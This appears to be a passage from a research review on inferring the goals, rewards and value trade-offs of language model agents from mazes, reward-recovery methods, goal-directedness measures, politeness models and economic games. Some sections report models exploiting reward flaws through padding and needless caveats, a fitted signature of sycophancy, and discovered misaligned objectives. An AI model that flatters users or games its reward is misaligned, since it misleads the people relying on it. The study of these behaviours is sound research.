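We can apply their condition to a variation on that example, in which a second drug again holds every patient's blood pressure at a fixed level. Suppose a share p of the original patients already had this blood pressure, and among them treatment A succeeded in 80% of cases and treatment B in 10%. The data don't show how the other patients would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure. The system might believe that A would always fail for them and that B would always succeed. In that case, it would put A's advantage at

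0.7p − (1 − p) = 1.7p − 1

This is positive only if p is above 59%, and we can be sure that the system will choose A only in that case. If p is lower, some set of beliefs fits all the data and leads the system to choose B. More data from the same population would not help, but data from a population where this blood pressure is more common could help.

The condition allows for every set of beliefs that fits the data, however strange. An observer with good reason to think the system expects similar patients to respond similarly could make a prediction at a lower p. The condition also assumes that the system always chooses what it believes is best. A language model agent that sometimes chooses otherwise could choose B even when p is well above 59%.

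## Goals inferred from the trajectories of language model agents

When an agent's instructions state its goal, researchers can check whether that goal explains its moves. Arghal and colleagues did this with the text mazes described earlier. They told the agent, GPT-OSS-20B, to take as few steps as possible, and compared its moves with the shortest routes. Their results show how well a known goal describes the agent's behaviour, whereas Bayesian inverse planning chooses between candidate goals.

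The mazes came in five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and six wall densities, from open rooms to mazes without circular paths. The researchers estimated the agent's policy by counting its moves over repeated runs at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 79% in the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 67% in the densest mazes.

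The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly changed performance across 300 pairs of mazes. They conclude that the agent responds to the task rather than to incidental features of a maze, but this test could miss a directional bias. Okcu and colleagues found that the same model leans towards moving right before it has reasoned. Such a bias helps when the goal is on the right and hurts when it is on the left, so if goals lie equally often on both sides, reflecting every maze leaves average performance unchanged.

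These results apply only to mazes that the agent can see in full. When the agent could not see distant squares, it retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen, as did the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking. Arghal and colleagues left these mazes out of the main study because they could not tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

### The useless key

In one variant, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door on the way to the goal. It always reached the goal, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In a third variant, a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths to the goal, and the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs.

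These figures are hard to interpret without baselines. In the maze without a door, only about 3% of moves were non-optimal, so the 75% is a share of few moves, and some of those would have approached the key by chance. For the two-path maze, the researchers ran a control without the key but do not report how often the agent took the same path in that control. The 67.3% over 100 runs has a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 76%, which is a clear preference if the agent took that path half the time without the key, but the key made no difference if the agent already went that way two-thirds of the time out of a directional habit.

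Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, but there are at least two other explanations. In a summary for general readers, they note that a wrong objective, a misunderstood situation and a failure to plan can look very similar from the outside.

The agent could plausibly misunderstand the maze because the prompt explains how keys and doors work, stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, and shows an example maze with both. An agent that confused the example with the real maze, or expected a door to appear, would have a good reason to collect the key. Doing so has no downside in the two-path maze, so a preference for the key there does not show that the agent values keys for their own sake.

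A planning error is the third possibility. An agent that simply miscalculates its route should stray towards the key no more often than towards an empty square in the same place. Researchers could measure that rate and then test two new mazes without doors. The three explanations predict different results:

| Object in the maze | Extra visits if keys attract the agent | Extra visits if it misreads the task | Extra visits if it plans badly |
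|---|---|---|---|
| A key, with a prompt that never mentions doors | Yes | No | No |
| A pebble, with a prompt explaining that pebbles open doors | No | Yes | No |

Moving the key further from the route would also show how much the agent values it. An agent that values the key at about three steps should rarely make a ten-step detour to get it. Testing the agent on mirror images of each maze as well, and analysing the two orientations separately, would reveal any habit of turning one way.

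### Decoding the agent's picture of the maze

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to find out whether the agent's mistakes came from a wrong picture of the maze. Before the agent began to reason, a probe with one hidden layer identified the contents of about 70% of squares overall. In 11 × 11 mazes it identified 76%, compared with only 39% for a linear probe. The better probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls.

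The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 58% of the agent's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map. The researchers attribute many of the agent's failures to inaccurate internal representations rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.

Moves that were right in the real maze but wrong on the decoded map weaken this conclusion. The reported averages for 15 × 15 mazes imply that, of every 100 moves, about 66 were right on both maps, 13 only on the decoded map, 13 only in the real maze, and 8 on neither. The decoded map therefore explains about 13 apparent mistakes but makes about as many correct moves look like mistakes. Across all maze sizes, 87% of moves were right in the real maze and 82.5% were right on the decoded map. The agent evidently had information about the maze that the probe did not recover. Allowing several possible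 positions for the agent and the goal raised the decoded map's score, but it also widened the set of moves that counted as correct.

After the model reasoned, the map that probes decoded from its activity was less accurate (60% of squares, down from 75%), but a probe for the agent's next move was more accurate (66.5%, up from 41.5%). The model seems to replace a broad picture of the maze with a decision about the next step.

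It is less clear whether the model uses the information that the probes read. Replacing its activity at a single layer with activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal had moved never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing the activity at every layer changed the move, but that comes close to showing the model a different maze. Even a successful intervention on the model's representation of the goal's location would not show that the agent is trying to reach it, since an agent avoiding that square would also need to know where it is.

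### Recovering the objective of training

Inverse reinforcement learning can also use a language model's written answers to recover the reward that shaped the model in training. Researchers can check such a method by training a model on a known reward and seeing whether the method recovers it.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to infer a language model's reward from its outputs. They trained two small models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then searched for a reward that scores the trained model's outputs above the original model's for the same prompts. In a toy version with 500 short sentences, the recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Its rank correlation with the true reward (Kendall's tau) was only 0.40, where 1 means identical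 orderings.

In the full experiment, the recovered rewards classified toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, slightly better than the true reward. They are therefore useful toxicity classifiers, but they must differ from the true reward because they match the labels more often than it does. The researchers also made the task easier by pairing non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original, a selection that already reflected the goal to be inferred.

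In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing the two models' answers without labelling them. They assume that training reached the optimum described earlier, with the original model as the reference. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the original and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer.

Suppose training made answer A four times as likely and left answer B's probability unchanged. If the original model wrote one of these answers and the trained model wrote the other, the odds are 4 to 1 that the trained model wrote A. A network that learns these odds has learned the difference in reward between the answers without using either model's probabilities.

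Beigi and colleagues tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The same answer scored higher under both rewards in 84 to 88% of pairs. New models trained on the recovered rewards achieved, on average, about 94% of the original improvement in true reward.

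Retraining tests whether the recovered reward leads to the same behaviour, but several different rewards could lead to that behaviour. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't aim to recover the exact reward. In their comparison, a standard method that trains on the two models' answers without a separate reward network regained 99% of the improvement.

A separate reward is useful because researchers can inspect it. Beigi and colleagues split the network's internal activity into simpler features and looked for those that were unusually active when a model exploited a flaw in its reward. For a model that had learned to write too much, they found 22 such features, including ones for padding, repetition and unnecessary caveats. This step requires at least a hundred examples of the flaw, so it is poorly suited to finding problems nobody has noticed.

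*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) uses a method called Obj-Disco to look for unnoticed objectives. Obj-Disco starts with the reward for each answer and copies of the model saved throughout training, which is more information than IR³ starts with. One language model reads how the answers changed during training and proposes objectives in plain words, such as giving longer responses. Other language models score the answers on each objective. The method keeps the objective that best explains the reward, then repeats the process on the prompts where that objective explains the reward worst. Obj-Disco therefore describes in words a reward that the researchers can already compute, whereas IR³ infers a reward from behaviour.

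In controlled tests, the true reward combined three objectives the researchers chose. New models trained on the discovered objectives earned more than 90% as much true reward as models trained on the true reward itself. This ratio does not subtract what a model earned before training. By the same measure, the original model in Beigi and colleagues' comparison would score 47%, so a model that scores 90% could have made less than 90% of the improvement. The ratio also doesn't show whether the discovered descriptions match the three chosen objectives.

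Obj-Disco stood out more from the alternatives in a test with a public reward model for helpfulness. It found a misaligned objective, such as becoming more permissive about illegal acts, in 58.8% of 34 trials. The best alternative, which chose from a fixed list of 15 objectives, did so in 44.1%. People had more difficulty using the results. When they saw example answers selected to illustrate an objective, they picked the correct objective from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

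None of these experiments involved an agent acting over several steps in an environment. The first two methods capture only how training changed a model. If the original model had a tendency that training did not change, the recovered reward would not include it, however strongly it influenced the model's behaviour.

### Measuring how goal-directed an agent is

An inferred reward does not show how strongly an agent pursues it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure this by how much better a utility function predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. For one decision with k options, their score is

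max over β of E[ln P_β(a)] + ln k

Here P_β is the softmax rule for the candidate utility, and E is the average over the agent's actual choices. The score for several decisions is the sum of their individual scores.

In one example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best softmax model also predicts 80%, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

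We can apply the same calculation to the useless key by treating the choice between the two equal paths as one decision. A 67.3% preference for the key then scores 0.06 out of a possible 0.69, so assuming the agent wants the key predicts its choice only slightly better than a coin toss.

The measure searches over every value of β, so doubling the utilities does not change the score. This avoids confusing precision with the scale of utility. β can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such scores a minus sign if researchers want to distinguish seeking from avoiding.

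The tests of the measure used simulated agents in a small grid with a cliff. Scores fell as the agents acted more randomly. They also fell for optimal agents when the goal covered more squares, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score stayed high when the measure instead used the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The agents went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described them better than the one they were optimal for.

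The measure cannot distinguish means from ends either. Suppose a mouse can get cheese only by pressing a lever. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse will appear at least as goal-directed towards the lever as towards the cheese, if we allow any utility function over each.

The score also depends on what the researcher chooses to measure. Any agent that always acts the same way in a given situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. They also note that the score can change with the situations the agent meets.

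Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures based on performance confuse not trying with not being able. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

In one of their tasks, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is noisy. To assess its capability, the researchers separately ask it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. If this agent's towers average 16.8 cm, random towers 15 cm, and the model's own towers 15.9 cm, the model's goal-directedness is 0.9/1.8, or 0.5.

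Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once.

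The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. The score also differed from task performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan which tower to build, so it received a lower score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not close the gap.

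The method assumes that models perform as well as they can on the short tests. A model that always measured each block only once would seem to be poor at measuring, and could receive a perfect goal-directedness score for making full use of that limited ability. Everitt and colleagues also treat the number of measurements in the height test as a separate sign of goal-directedness. This is hard to reconcile with using the same test to measure capability, because a model that put in less effort would appear less capable and so get a higher score.

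A model with a low score may still have goals. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, and Everitt and colleagues note that training may have taught a model to keep its answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements.

### Whether goal-directedness is an objective property

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. Some of their objections concern extreme cases. If the grid contains no cheese, wandering looks the same as searching for cheese. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every action is equally good for a mouse that wants to reach the hole.

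MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero in both cases, provided the utility depends only on the outcome. This is reasonable if the score measures evidence, since behaviour that cannot affect an outcome is no evidence of whether the agent wants it.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that conditioning on capability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could resolve these cases. But when every action leads to the same result, actual, random and best possible performance are all equal, and Everitt and colleagues' formula becomes zero divided by zero. Conditioning is more useful when an agent has some influence but limited ability. Suppose one mouse always follows its nose, which is right 80% of the time, while another has a perfect sense of smell but goes the wrong way one time in five. Both score 0.19 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it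 −1, the first mouse scores 1 on Everitt and colleagues' measure and the second scores 0.6.

A more serious objection is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Knowing what the mouse is able to do doesn't help us choose between these descriptions. We can distinguish some of them by changing the environment, for example by replacing the cheese with bread, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

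*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to the worry that goals are only interpretations by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, because it scores behaviour against stated candidate goals. Much of Rajcic and Søgaard's point still stands, since they regard the score as describing the fit between a system and a model of it. But the score need not be arbitrary, because researchers who agree on the environment, the variables and the candidate goals should get the same result, and they can test whether the best candidate predicts behaviour elsewhere.

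Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly. The evidence is weak, because running each network on examples from both tasks should reveal which one it had learned, so the weights do contain the information that the classifier failed to extract.

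Rajcic and Søgaard's concern about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, so a mouse that walks away may be bluffing. A measure would have to assume something about each mouse's beliefs, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible strategies grows. Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying agents in realistic simulations instead, without first attributing goals to them. They acknowledge that people may come to use the agents in ways the simulations did not anticipate.

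For the agent with the useless key, a capability test would help assess one of the three explanations, a planning error. The agent made almost no mistakes in the harder maze with a locked door, so it could probably plan the simpler route. This makes a planning error less likely, but it does not show whether the agent was attracted to the key or believed it would need it. Everitt and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish between these two explanations either, because it assumes that the agent has understood the task.

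## Weights on competing aims in speech and in games

When an agent's aims conflict, an observer wants to know how much of one it will give up for another. Two studies have estimated these trade-offs in language models while allowing for imperfect choices. One fits a model of polite speech to remarks about things like a friend's cake or poem. The other fits a utility function and five kinds of error to choices in games about money and the environment.

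### Why a speaker might say "not terrible"

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, developed the speech model for people. The speaker chooses a remark u by weighing three utilities:

U(u) = w_inf ln P(true rating | u) + w_soc E[rating | u] + w_pre ln P(φ | u)

The probabilities and the expected rating describe what a listener would believe after hearing the remark. The informational term is highest when the listener learns the true rating. The social term is the rating the listener comes to expect, assuming a higher rating feels better. The presentational term rewards the speaker for appearing to have a certain balance of aims, φ, which runs from 0 (only kindness) to 1 (only informing). The three weights sum to 1, and the softmax rule with precision α converts the utilities into choice probabilities.

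The imagined listener does a kind of inverse planning. It infers the rating and the speaker's aims by assuming the remark came from a simpler speaker who cares only about informing and being kind.

Suppose a cake deserves one star out of five. After "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars. After "not terrible", the figures are 0.1 and 3 stars, and after "amazing" they are 0.02 and 4.8 stars. The listener also concludes that the speaker wants to be both honest and kind with probability 0.6 after "not terrible" and 0.2 after either of the others. The utilities are then:

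| Remark | Informational | Social | Presentational | First two, equal weights | All three, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | −0.22 | 1.2 | −1.61 | 0.49 | −0.21 |
| "Not terrible" | −2.30 | 3.0 | −0.51 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| "Amazing" | −3.91 | 4.8 | −1.61 | 0.44 | −0.24 |

With only the first two utilities, "not terrible" is never the best remark, however we divide the weight between them. With all three and an α of 5, the speaker says it 68% of the time.

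Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people what a speaker would say about work that deserved from zero to three hearts. The speaker wanted to be informative, to be kind, or both. When the work was bad and the speaker wanted both, people often chose negated remarks such as "It wasn't terrible". The full model explained 97% of the variance in their choices. This fell to 92% without the presentational term, but only to 96% without the social term. However, a comparison that penalises flexible models favoured the full model over its closest rival by more than 50,000 to 1.

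### Fitting the speech model to language models

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Inside you are many wolves*) applies this model to language models. Each language model read a short story that gave the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and then chose among eight remarks: "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations.

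In a separate task, the language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a speaker with a given opinion of the cake thought it was, for example, "not bad". The fit uses these answers as the literal meanings. Without them, a language model with an unusual interpretation of a word could seem to have unusual aims.

On held-out stories, the fitted parameters gave predictions with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random, which are an easy baseline to beat. If the error is averaged over the eight remarks, it would also be 0.03 if a language model always made the same remark and the fit gave that remark a probability of only 54%, with the rest spread evenly over the other seven.

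Human answers are a harder baseline to beat. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave language models the original task with hearts. Without any fitting, the frequencies of human answers matched GPT-4o's answers with an error of 0.026 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's with an error of 0.048. The two studies used different rating scales, so their errors are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the fitted weights may add little beyond what human answers already predict. Murthy and colleagues also don't report how well models with fewer or different utilities fit.

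### Reasoning effort, prompts and training

Murthy and colleagues compared models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no, low and medium reasoning effort. When the models had no instructions about the speaker's aims, φ was 0.23 higher with low effort than with none, and 0.21 higher with medium effort. The reasoning models therefore chose remarks that would make a speaker look more concerned with informing. The weight on informing itself was also higher for Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models, but not significantly so for Google's.

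Reasoning may not be the cause, because the study compared different models with and without it: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and o4-mini with ChatGPT-4o. Only the comparison between low and medium reasoning effort used the same model, and it showed no significant difference in φ.

System prompts had larger effects. Telling a model to be informative raised φ and the informational weight, while telling it to make someone feel good lowered both, φ sharply, and raised the presentational weight. These shifts were larger than those Yoon and colleagues found in people. Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, conclude that prompts can easily make language models give up some values for others, whereas people keep a more balanced trade-off.

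The language models also got stronger instructions than people did, though. People read that the speaker wanted to make the listener feel good but "not necessarily" give informative feedback. The models read that the speaker wanted to make the listener feel good "rather than" give informative feedback, and the system prompt repeated this. A fair comparison would give both groups the same sentence once.

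Murthy and colleagues also propose a signature of sycophancy, the tendency to put pleasing users ahead of telling the truth. The signature is a low φ and a high presentational weight, with low informational and social weights. All three model families showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good, so their fitted weights were higher for seeming kind than for the listener's feelings.

This distinction is hard to draw from the choices. Yoon and colleagues show that a speaker who wants to seem kind prefers over-the-top praise, as does a speaker who wants the listener to feel good. A language model that answers "amazing" whatever the rating could have either a high social weight or a high presentational weight with a φ of 0. The study reports no parameter recovery test of whether the fit can distinguish the two.

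In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two datasets of preferred answers, using two training methods, and refitted the speech model at regular points during training. Training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasises following instructions and truthfulness, led to higher informational weights. Training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness, led to higher social weights. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, and the differences between Qwen and Llama persisted throughout.

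Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback dataset or training method. But both models had already been through their developers' instruction tuning, so the lasting differences could come from that stage instead. The weights fitted to Llama's answers may also partly reflect confusion about the task. In Zhao and Hawkins's version, the same Llama model's answers before the feedback training had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's, and small models often failed at the multiple-choice format altogether.

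### Whether the weights mean the same for people and models

The size of a weight depends on the unit of its utility. Social utility is measured in rating points, and the gap between the worst and best ratings is 3 on the human scale of hearts but 4 on the language models' scale of stars. If a person and a language model would give up the same amount of information to raise a listener's expectations from the worst rating to the best, the ratio of social to informational weight would be a quarter lower for the language model. The human fit also included a penalty for longer remarks, which Murthy and colleagues left out because their models only picked from a list. If a language model avoids negated remarks for some other reason, the fit can only account for that by changing the three weights.

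Even for people, the weights depend heavily on which utilities the model includes. When people's goal was to be informative, the full model gave weights of 0.36 to informing, 0.02 to kindness and 0.62 to presentation. Removing the kindness term, despite its near-zero weight, raised the informational weight to 0.77 and lowered the presentational one to 0.23, while the variance explained across all conditions barely changed. Two very different sets of weights can therefore describe human choices almost equally well. The statistical comparison favours the full set of utilities for people, but nobody has shown that it would for language models, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might describe language models better.

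Language models also vary their choices less than people do. Zhao and Hawkins found that people's answers in each situation were spread over several remarks, while even the best models usually gave the same answer, despite a sampling temperature of 1. Such consistent choices narrow the range of possible weights but don't determine their exact values.

The speech model also covers only eight remarks. When Zhao and Hawkins let people and language models write their own feedback, only 42% of the 1,248 responses used an evaluative adjective in the way the speech model assumes. Negation, the main evidence for the presentational term, appeared in 6.6% of those. The language models hedged more than people did when the feedback was positive, but human judges still preferred the language models' feedback to people's in 66% of comparisons.

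A language model might also produce polite phrases because they are common in its training data, without weighing competing aims. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* treats people's polite speech as a mixture of strategy and convention, and separates the two with an artificial language in which the most useful form need not be the most frequent. The same test on language models would show whether the fitted weights reflect how useful a remark is to the listener or only how common it is.

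### A utility function for three games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated trade-offs between money, equality and the environment. Their utility function is

U = (1/10) { w_m[(1 − a)X + aY] − w_q|X − Y| + w_e E }

Here X is the agent's own total payoff in tokens, Y is its partner's, and E is an environmental outcome. The altruism parameter a divides the material weight w_m between the two players, so an agent with a = 0 cares only about its own payoff and one with a = 0.5 cares about both equally. A positive w_q means the agent dislikes a gap between the payoffs, and a negative w_q means it likes one.

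The researchers require w_m + |w_q| + w_e = 1. This fixes the scale of utility, which choices alone can't separate from precision. Choices reveal only a and the ratios between the weights. For example, if an agent ignores inequality and values a unit of environmental benefit as much as two tokens, its environmental weight is twice its material weight. The constraint then makes the environmental weight 2/3 and the material weight 1/3.

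The constraint also means that one weight can rise only if another falls. When the weight on inequality is near zero, a low environmental weight and a high material weight are therefore the same finding.

Five behavioural parameters allow for imperfect choice:

| Parameter | What it allows the agent to do |
|---|---|
| Precision, β | Choose a worse action, more often when the loss is small |
| Discount factor, δ | Give later rounds less weight |
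| One-step planning, ω | Ignore later rounds completely in a share of decisions |
| Repetition bias, b | Favour or avoid its previous action |
| Lapse rate, ε | Choose at random in a share of decisions |

In each round the agent chooses a whole number from 0 to 10, and the probability of action x is

P(x) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full(x) + ω p_one(x)] + ε/11

Both p_full and p_one are softmax probabilities that include the repetition bias. The action values in p_full count all remaining rounds, while those in p_one count only the current round.

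In the public goods game, for example, a contributed token might return 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.9 to the partner. In the last round, an agent that cares only about payoffs, with weight a on its partner's and 1 − a on its own, should contribute if 0.9a > 0.4(1 − a), which is true when a is above about 0.31.

Earlier rounds are harder to interpret. Suppose the partner contributes 10 tokens after any round in which the agent gave at least 5, and nothing otherwise. Giving 5 costs a selfish agent 2 tokens now but brings in 9 next round. A selfish agent that plans ahead will therefore give 5 until the last round, unless its δ is below 0.22, in which case it will give nothing. A selfish agent that looks only one step ahead will also give nothing. An observer who assumed one-step planning would therefore mistake the forward-planning agent's giving for concern about its partner.

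The second game is a collective-risk dilemma, in which both players may lose part of their remaining tokens if their contributions fall short of a threshold. In the third, they draw on a common resource that can collapse. All three games last from one to five rounds. The prompt states the partner's rule, so unlike in level-k studies, the researchers don't have to infer the agent's beliefs about its partner. The environmental outcome never affects anyone's tokens. In some public goods scenarios, contributing harms the environment, which helps separate concern for the partner from concern for the environment.

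### Personas as known targets

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They wrote 24 personas, each a paragraph describing what the agent should value. Twenty-three correspond to definite weights in the utility function, and the last describes an agent indifferent to everything. A control condition had no persona. For each game, model and persona, they ran 100 scenarios ten times each and another 400 once each.

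The same models and personas also answered 15 elicitation instruments, which are short choice tasks of the kind economists use to measure people's preferences. Ten came from earlier research and five were new. In one, the model divides money between itself and a passive recipient, and in another it chooses between money and retiring carbon emission permits. The researchers fitted the same utility function to these answers, with only precision and lapses as sources of error, because a single choice involves no planning.

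The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource game and 0.83 in elicitation. These correlations pool all the weights and depend heavily on the extreme personas. The average estimates show where the agreement is weaker:

| Intended value | Games | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
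| Altruism 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Material 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Material 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The method clearly separates a selfish persona from a generous one. But in the games, it gives almost the same average for intended material weights of 1/3 and 1/2.

An estimated weight can differ from its target for several reasons, because a persona determines the agent's instructions but not what the agent then values. The prompts also describe weights in words. In one prompt, the instruction to give the environment "particularly strong consideration" corresponds to a target of 0.5. If a model acted as though the phrase meant 0.6, an estimate of 0.6 would count as an error even though it described the model's choices correctly.

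### Generous in elicitation, selfish in games

Without a persona, all three models weighted the other person's payoff about as much as their own in elicitation, but their altruism weight was close to zero in every game. The environmental weight was also high in elicitation but much lower in the games, and almost zero in the resource game. Inequality had little weight in either setting.

The prior for altruism is uniform, with a mean of 0.5, so uninformative tasks would also have produced an estimate near 0.5. Uninformative tasks are unlikely to explain the elicitation result, since the same tasks gave estimates of 0.01 and 0.96 for the personas with altruism of 0 and 1.

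Abels and colleagues then used the parameters from elicitation to predict choices in the last round of each game, where planning no longer matters. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money and left their partners with little.

In the other two games, partners often did well even though altruism was close to zero. Preventing a collective loss protects both players, and taking less of a crowded resource can raise a player's own earnings. A good result for the partner or the environment is therefore weak evidence that a player cares about either.

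Several differences between the tasks could explain the gap. A partner in a game makes choices, unlike a passive recipient, and the word "partner" or the stated rules may suggest a contest in which players look after themselves. The researchers used only one description for each game, so they can't tell how much the wording matters. Reasoning effort may also have differed, since the supplement lists low effort for elicitation but no setting for the games.

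### Predicting held-out choices and other games

The researchers tested the full model against four simpler versions on scenarios not used to fit it. One assumed optimal planning with the intended weights. Two others kept the intended weights but fitted either precision alone or all five behavioural parameters. The last fitted the weights but assumed nearly perfect choice. The full model generally predicted better than all four. Its advantage over the version with intended weights and all five behavioural parameters was smaller, but significant on every measure in every game. Letting the weights differ from the intended ones therefore improves prediction even when the model already allows for errors.

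The comparison with nearly perfect choice is less informative, because that version sets precision to 10,000. For a purely selfish agent, an action that earns a tenth of a token less than the best one then has a relative probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. A few small mistakes by the agent would ruin the model's predictions. The comparisons leave out an intermediate model with fitted weights and fitted precision but no other errors. Without it, we can't tell whether discounting, one-step planning, repetition and lapses improve the predictions.

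Abels and colleagues also used all the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in another. These predictions usually matched the actual choice at least as often as those of an optimal planner with the intended weights. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best. Parameters from the resource game transferred less well to the public goods game, where they always predicted the resulting payoffs and environmental effects less accurately than the optimal planner did.

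This is useful evidence that behaviour in one game can substitute for knowing the persona. It is weaker evidence that the models have stable preferences of their own. Each persona's prompt was the same in every game, so a model that only followed its instructions would also show similar weights across games.

### Separating preferences from errors

Abels and colleagues estimate the weights and the behavioural parameters together by Bayesian inference. If low contributions could come from either selfishness or short-sightedness, the estimate of altruism reflects that uncertainty. This is better than assuming particular errors in advance, but the result still depends on the priors and on the list of possible errors.

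The priors favour accurate, far-sighted choice. They put 95% probability on precision being above about 10, so a selfish agent choosing between two actions takes the one that earns one more token at least 73% of the time. Full weight on the future (δ = 1) has eight times the prior density of half weight (δ = 0.5), and the priors similarly favour low rates of one-step planning and lapses. When the data fit several explanations, the model will therefore tend to explain odd behaviour as a preference rather than as error or short-sightedness.

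With several thousand decisions per fit, the priors should rarely determine which explanation is favored. An explanation that gave each of 4,000 decisions a 0.1% higher probability would have a likelihood about 55 times higher, which outweighs a prior ratio of 8. The priors matter when two explanations predict nearly the same choices. For instance, one-step planning and a discount factor of zero are identical in this model.

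The list of errors is a stronger assumption. Suppose a language model tends to contribute 5 because it is halfway between 0 and 10. None of the five parameters describes this habit, so it would appear in the fit as low precision, a repetition bias or a change in the weights. This is an example of the general result that behaviour alone can't separate a planner from its reward.

The supplement reports checks that the sampling algorithm converged, but no parameter recovery on simulated agents. The personas partly fill this gap by providing targets for the weights. They provide none for the five behavioural parameters, so the study does not test whether its estimates of discounting or one-step planning are right.

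One result shows why simulated agents are necessary. For the persona that cares only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the resource game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the resource game, or choices in that game may reveal too little about this weight. For example, when the stock is full and regrows by 10 units a round, the players can take up to 10 units in total without affecting the environment. Simulating an agent with a weight of 1 in the same scenarios would help to distinguish these explanations. If the fit returned a value near 1, the language models' behaviour would be the likely cause of the low weight. If it returned 0.42, the problem would lie in the game or the method.

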